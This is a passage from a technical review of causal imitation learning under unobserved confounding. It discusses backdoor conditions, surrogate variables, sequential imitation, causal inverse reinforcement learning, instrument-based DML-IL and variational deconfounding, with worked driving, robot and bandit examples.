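P(y | do(π)) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) π(x|z) P(y|x,z) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x,z) = P(y)

The first step uses the backdoor condition. Given z, the expert's choice is independent of the hidden causes of the reward, so imposing x has the same effect on the reward as the expert choosing it. This is causal consistency for rewards, with z in place of the state. The second step replaces the policy with the expert's frequencies.

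The imitator doesn't need to know P(y|x,z), because that term appears unchanged on both sides. It can therefore match the expert's return without being able to estimate it. Conversely, in another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one could compute every policy's return if the rewards were recorded, but no policy matches the expert.

No suitable set exists if a hidden cause U directly affects both the action X and the reward Y. The only variable between X and Y on the path X ← U → Y is U, which was not recorded, so the imitator cannot block the path. The xor bandit and the driving task used to test CAIL-R both have such a hidden cause. A diagram can make the bounds unnecessary only if it rules out this path.

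#### When a recorded variable does harm

Meeting the condition can also require an imitator to ignore some data. In one test on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues included the braking of a car in the left lane. That car reacts to a tail light, which the driver also sees, and to the weather, which also affects the reward. In this version the tail light doesn't affect the reward directly. An imitator that uses only the speed of the car in front meets the condition, and its reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.0018 (the sum of absolute differences). The difference was 0.2937 for a clone that also used the left-lane car's braking.

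Using the left-lane car's behaviour does harm because that behaviour has two causes, the light and the weather. If the car brakes while the light is off, the weather is the likely reason, so the light and the weather are related among cases where the car brakes. The driver responds to the light, so the driver's action also looks related to the weather in those cases. A clone that copies how often the driver takes each action, given what the left-lane car does, then reacts to the weather in a way the driver never did.

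Tagor and colleagues give a robot version of this problem. An ant-like robot's compass responds to both the robot's hidden orientation and the wind. In the demonstrations, the expert tends to turn right when the compass points east, but only because a gust influences both the compass and the expert's turn. If the winds are different when the clone runs, the clone steers into walls.

#### When the frequencies help

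Even if the condition fails, the particular numbers in the records may still make it possible to match the expert's reward. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the action affects a recorded variable W, which affects the reward. A hidden cause affects both the action and the reward. The expert and a policy that always plays 0 both earn 0.82, while we calculate that a clone of the expert earns 0.70.

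To find such a policy, the imitator needs recorded rewards or a stand-in for them. Zhang and colleagues call the stand-in a surrogate, meaning a recorded variable through which both the action and the hidden cause have all their influence on the reward. If the imitator can predict how its policy changes the surrogate, it can choose a policy that gives the surrogate the same distribution as under the expert. The reward then has the expert's distribution too. In a test where images of handwritten digits replaced W, the distance between this method's reward distribution and the expert's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

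### Several decisions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the backdoor condition to tasks with several actions. In their first example, a driver reacts to car horns, which the camera data omit. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. An imitator that sees all three positions can work out what the driver heard and earn the full reward of 1, but without a side camera it earns 0.5 whatever it does.

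Checking each action separately isn't enough to show that imitation will work. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are hidden fair coin flips. The expert's first action copies U₁, a recorded signal shows U₁ xor U₂, and the second action copies the signal. The reward is 1 if the xor of the two actions equals U₂, so the expert always earns it. An imitator has to choose its first action without seeing U₁, so copying the signal afterwards earns the reward only half the time, and no other policy does better. This example satisfies an older condition, designed for estimating the effects of a sequence of actions, even though imitation fails.

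Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last action. They replace the expert's last decision with the imitator's, check the action before it in the modified diagram, and continue back to the first action. This also identifies cases where a later action makes an earlier mistake harmless. For example, if the first action affects the reward only through the second, and the imitator's second action ignores the first, a mistake in the first doesn't affect the reward. In simulations where the demonstrator saw more than the imitator, the method compared favourably with existing ones.

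For an episode of a thousand steps, the full check takes too long and can require the policy to read an unmanageable number of variables. Tagor and colleagues use a window of recent steps instead. This is correct if influences last only a limited time and the causal structure is the same at every step.

Choosing the right variables doesn't prevent ordinary cloning errors from building up. Causal behavioural cloning, which copies how often the expert takes each action given those variables, reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze with the four-legged robot and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot, it reached 30.8%.

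All these results depend on the diagram. If it omits a hidden cause of both the action and the reward, the imitator may appear to match the expert when it doesn't. As with causal consistency, you can't detect this error from the records.

### Using a diagram to beat the expert

A clone that satisfies the backdoor condition earns the same reward as the expert, so it also repeats the expert's mistakes. To avoid this, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add knowledge of the reward in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their imitator looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert over all environments that fit both the diagram and the records. The 2024 objectives behind CAIL-R and CAIL-T use the same approach without a diagram that rules out confounding.

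Knowing the form of the reward can let an imitator outperform the expert. For example, let Z be a recorded fair coin and X the action, with a reward of 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they agree. The expert chooses X at random and earns 0.5. The imitator is given only that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, with 0 < α < γ. Playing 1 instead of 0 raises the reward by α when Z is 0 and lowers it by γ − α when Z is 1, so playing the opposite of Z is best under every reward in the family. An imitator that does this earns 1. Its advantage over the expert is γ/4 under any reward in the family, which is 0.5 for the true reward.

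This example has no hidden cause. If there is one, Ruan and colleagues need the diagram to show that recorded rewards would be enough to calculate every policy's return. The unrecorded reward function is then the only unknown, so the imitator can solve the standard program. That program doesn't multiply visits by a propensity, because the diagram makes the reward bounds unnecessary, but the guarantee still requires ν* ≤ 0.

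The program can even cover a hidden cause that affects both the action and the reward, provided the action influences the reward only through a recorded variable Z that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect. Ruan and colleagues then calculate the imitator's visits as

ρ_π(x,z) = P(x) Σ_{x′} P(z|x′)π(x′)

The imitator's action x′ changes only Z. The other factor, P(x), is still the frequency with which the expert chose each action, because the action the expert would have taken still carries information about the hidden cause.

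To improve on the expert, the imitator may have to use fewer variables than it could for cloning. Ruan and colleagues describe a two-step diagram in which cloning works if each action depends on its own recorded variable. Even with recorded rewards, we can't calculate the returns of other policies that use both variables, but we can calculate the returns of policies whose first action ignores its variable. Improving on the expert requires predicting what different action frequencies would do, whereas cloning requires only that the expert's frequencies lead to the expert's reward.

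Without a suitable diagram, the standard program can fail as it does in the xor bandit. Ruan and colleagues give a driving example with the same returns.

In simulations, causal inverse reinforcement learning outperformed the expert on a small two-step problem and on a driving task, while causal cloning roughly matched the expert. The driving task uses real highway speeds, but the experimenters wrote its reward function and told the imitator that the expected reward was monotone. The result shows that correct knowledge of the reward can help, but engineers working on real driving would need another source for that knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues also link consistently dominating the expert to parametric knowledge of the reward.

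### Earlier observations as instruments

The expert could see the hidden causes discussed so far, but records can also contain disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* illustrates both with airline tickets. Pricing experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which the data omit. Changes in operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, then shift the final price. An imitator should learn how the experts respond to demand without copying the random price shifts caused by costs.

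The method assumes that a recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

Here u_t is what only the expert sees, and ε_t is noise with an average of zero. The noise can also affect the states, so a clone may learn the noise's effects as if they were the expert's reactions. The method assumes the noise lasts fewer than k steps, so whatever happened up to step t − k is unrelated to ε_t.

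This makes the earlier history an instrument, a term from economics for a variable that influences a cause of interest, has no connection with the hidden disturbance, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Write h_t for everything recorded up to step t, and π_h(h_t) for the average of the expert's intended action given that history. If we average the equation for a_t over all cases with the same earlier history, the noise drops out:

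E[a_t | h_{t−k}] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}]

The left side comes from the records. The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model that generates the next k steps from the earlier history. It then searches for a policy whose actions on those generated histories match the expert's average actions.

A theorem limits how far this policy can fall short of a deterministic expert over T steps:

expert's return − imitator's return ≤ T²(cηκ + 2δ)

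In this formula, η is the training error, κ measures how weak the instrument is, c measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small shifts, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information remains unpredictable from the history. More demonstrations can reduce η but not δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall can't exceed T, so the theorem adds information only if δ is below 1/(2T), which is 0.001 for the 500-step trajectories in the paper's tests.

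The paper's assumptions only partly avoid the impossibility result of Theorem 1, although the paper says they avoid it. They allow the imitator to recover the best prediction of the expert's action from the history, which may not be enough to match the expert. If the expert's private information is a new coin flip at every step, as in a repeated xor bandit, the history gives no information about the current flip. The method would then recover the 50:50 policy, which earns half the expert's reward. The method works best when what the expert sees changes slowly and the noise fades quickly.

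The experiments follow this pattern. They used 40 recorded trajectories from a simulated ticket market and from three robot simulations in which only the expert saw a changing target speed. In the ticket market, DML-IL came closest to the expert when the noise lasted one step, while ordinary cloning did little better than a random policy. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as a method that does not try to infer what the expert saw.

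An engineer has to supply k or an upper limit on it, which the paper says generally can't be verified from the data. Statistical tests of independence can check it indirectly. The paper also warns against using the method in healthcare, where the effects of hidden causes often aren't additive.

### Practising to infer the hidden cause

An imitator that uses its own history faces another difficulty, because the expert's earlier actions reflected what the expert knew and the imitator's don't. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who slow down because the forecast warned of ice. A self-driving car trained on their records might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

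The problem is set in a five-armed bandit, a standard example from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. One arm pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4, and only the expert knows which arm is best. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator sees which pulls pay out. A clone with a memory learns to estimate the best arm from past pulls and payouts, which works on the expert's records. The next table shows our calculation of what happens when the clone pulls an arm itself.

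| What has happened | Clone's estimate that this arm is best | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One pull, which paid out | 82% | 43% |
| One pull, which paid nothing | 33% | 8% |

Even a failed pull raises the clone's estimate of the odds that the arm is the best one. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is best, and the clone treats its own pull as equally strong evidence. A failure cuts the odds only by a factor of three, so each failed pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm over any particular alternative. The clone can therefore repeat a bad choice indefinitely.

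The remedy is to infer the hidden cause only from how the environment responds. Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator practise in the environment, where its actions can't depend on a cause it doesn't see. A neural network trained on this practice learns to infer the hidden cause from the transitions. The network then labels the expert's recorded trajectories with the inferred cause, and the imitator learns what the expert does for each label. When it runs, the imitator keeps updating its estimate of the hidden cause and acts as the expert would under that estimate.

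In the bandit, this method performed as well as the ideal policy of this kind, which approaches the expert's behaviour as evidence builds up. Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on three control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped. They compared it with DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in each new situation the imitator meets. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, without asking the expert anything. Ordinary cloning did much worse on all three.

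The main assumption is that the hidden cause stays the same throughout an episode. Vuorio and colleagues point out that this may not hold on a long drive, where conditions change along the way. If the cause changes at every step, as in the theory behind the bounds, past transitions give no information about its current value. Even when the cause is fixed, the imitator needs time to infer it, so it may lose reward early on, and it can't benefit from this inference in a task with a single decision.

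Practice must also be safe, because the imitator acts before it knows the hidden cause. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone are enough in principle, but their proof requires infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations, each including every action in every state infinitely often.

Practice may not help if the hidden cause was more or less common in the demonstrations than it is where the imitator runs. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tennenholtz and colleagues construct two different expert policies, each paired with a different distribution of a hidden cause, that produce the same action frequencies. Suppose drivers braked on 70% of recorded trips. They may have braked only on ice, with 70% of trips icy, or only on dry roads, with 30% of trips icy. An imitator that can detect ice would need to know which explanation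 is true, but the frequencies fit both.

The imitator learns from practice how common ice is on its own roads, but not how common it was on the expert's. Knowing that 70% of the expert's trips were icy would rule out the second explanation, but it would not rule out a driver who always brakes on dry trips and brakes on four out of seven icy trips. If the recorded transitions show which trips were icy, for example because the cars took longer to stop, the imitator can see what the drivers did on icy and dry trips separately. If the hidden cause affects only the reward, the transitions don't show it, and the imitator must rely on the bounds or on one of the other assumptions.
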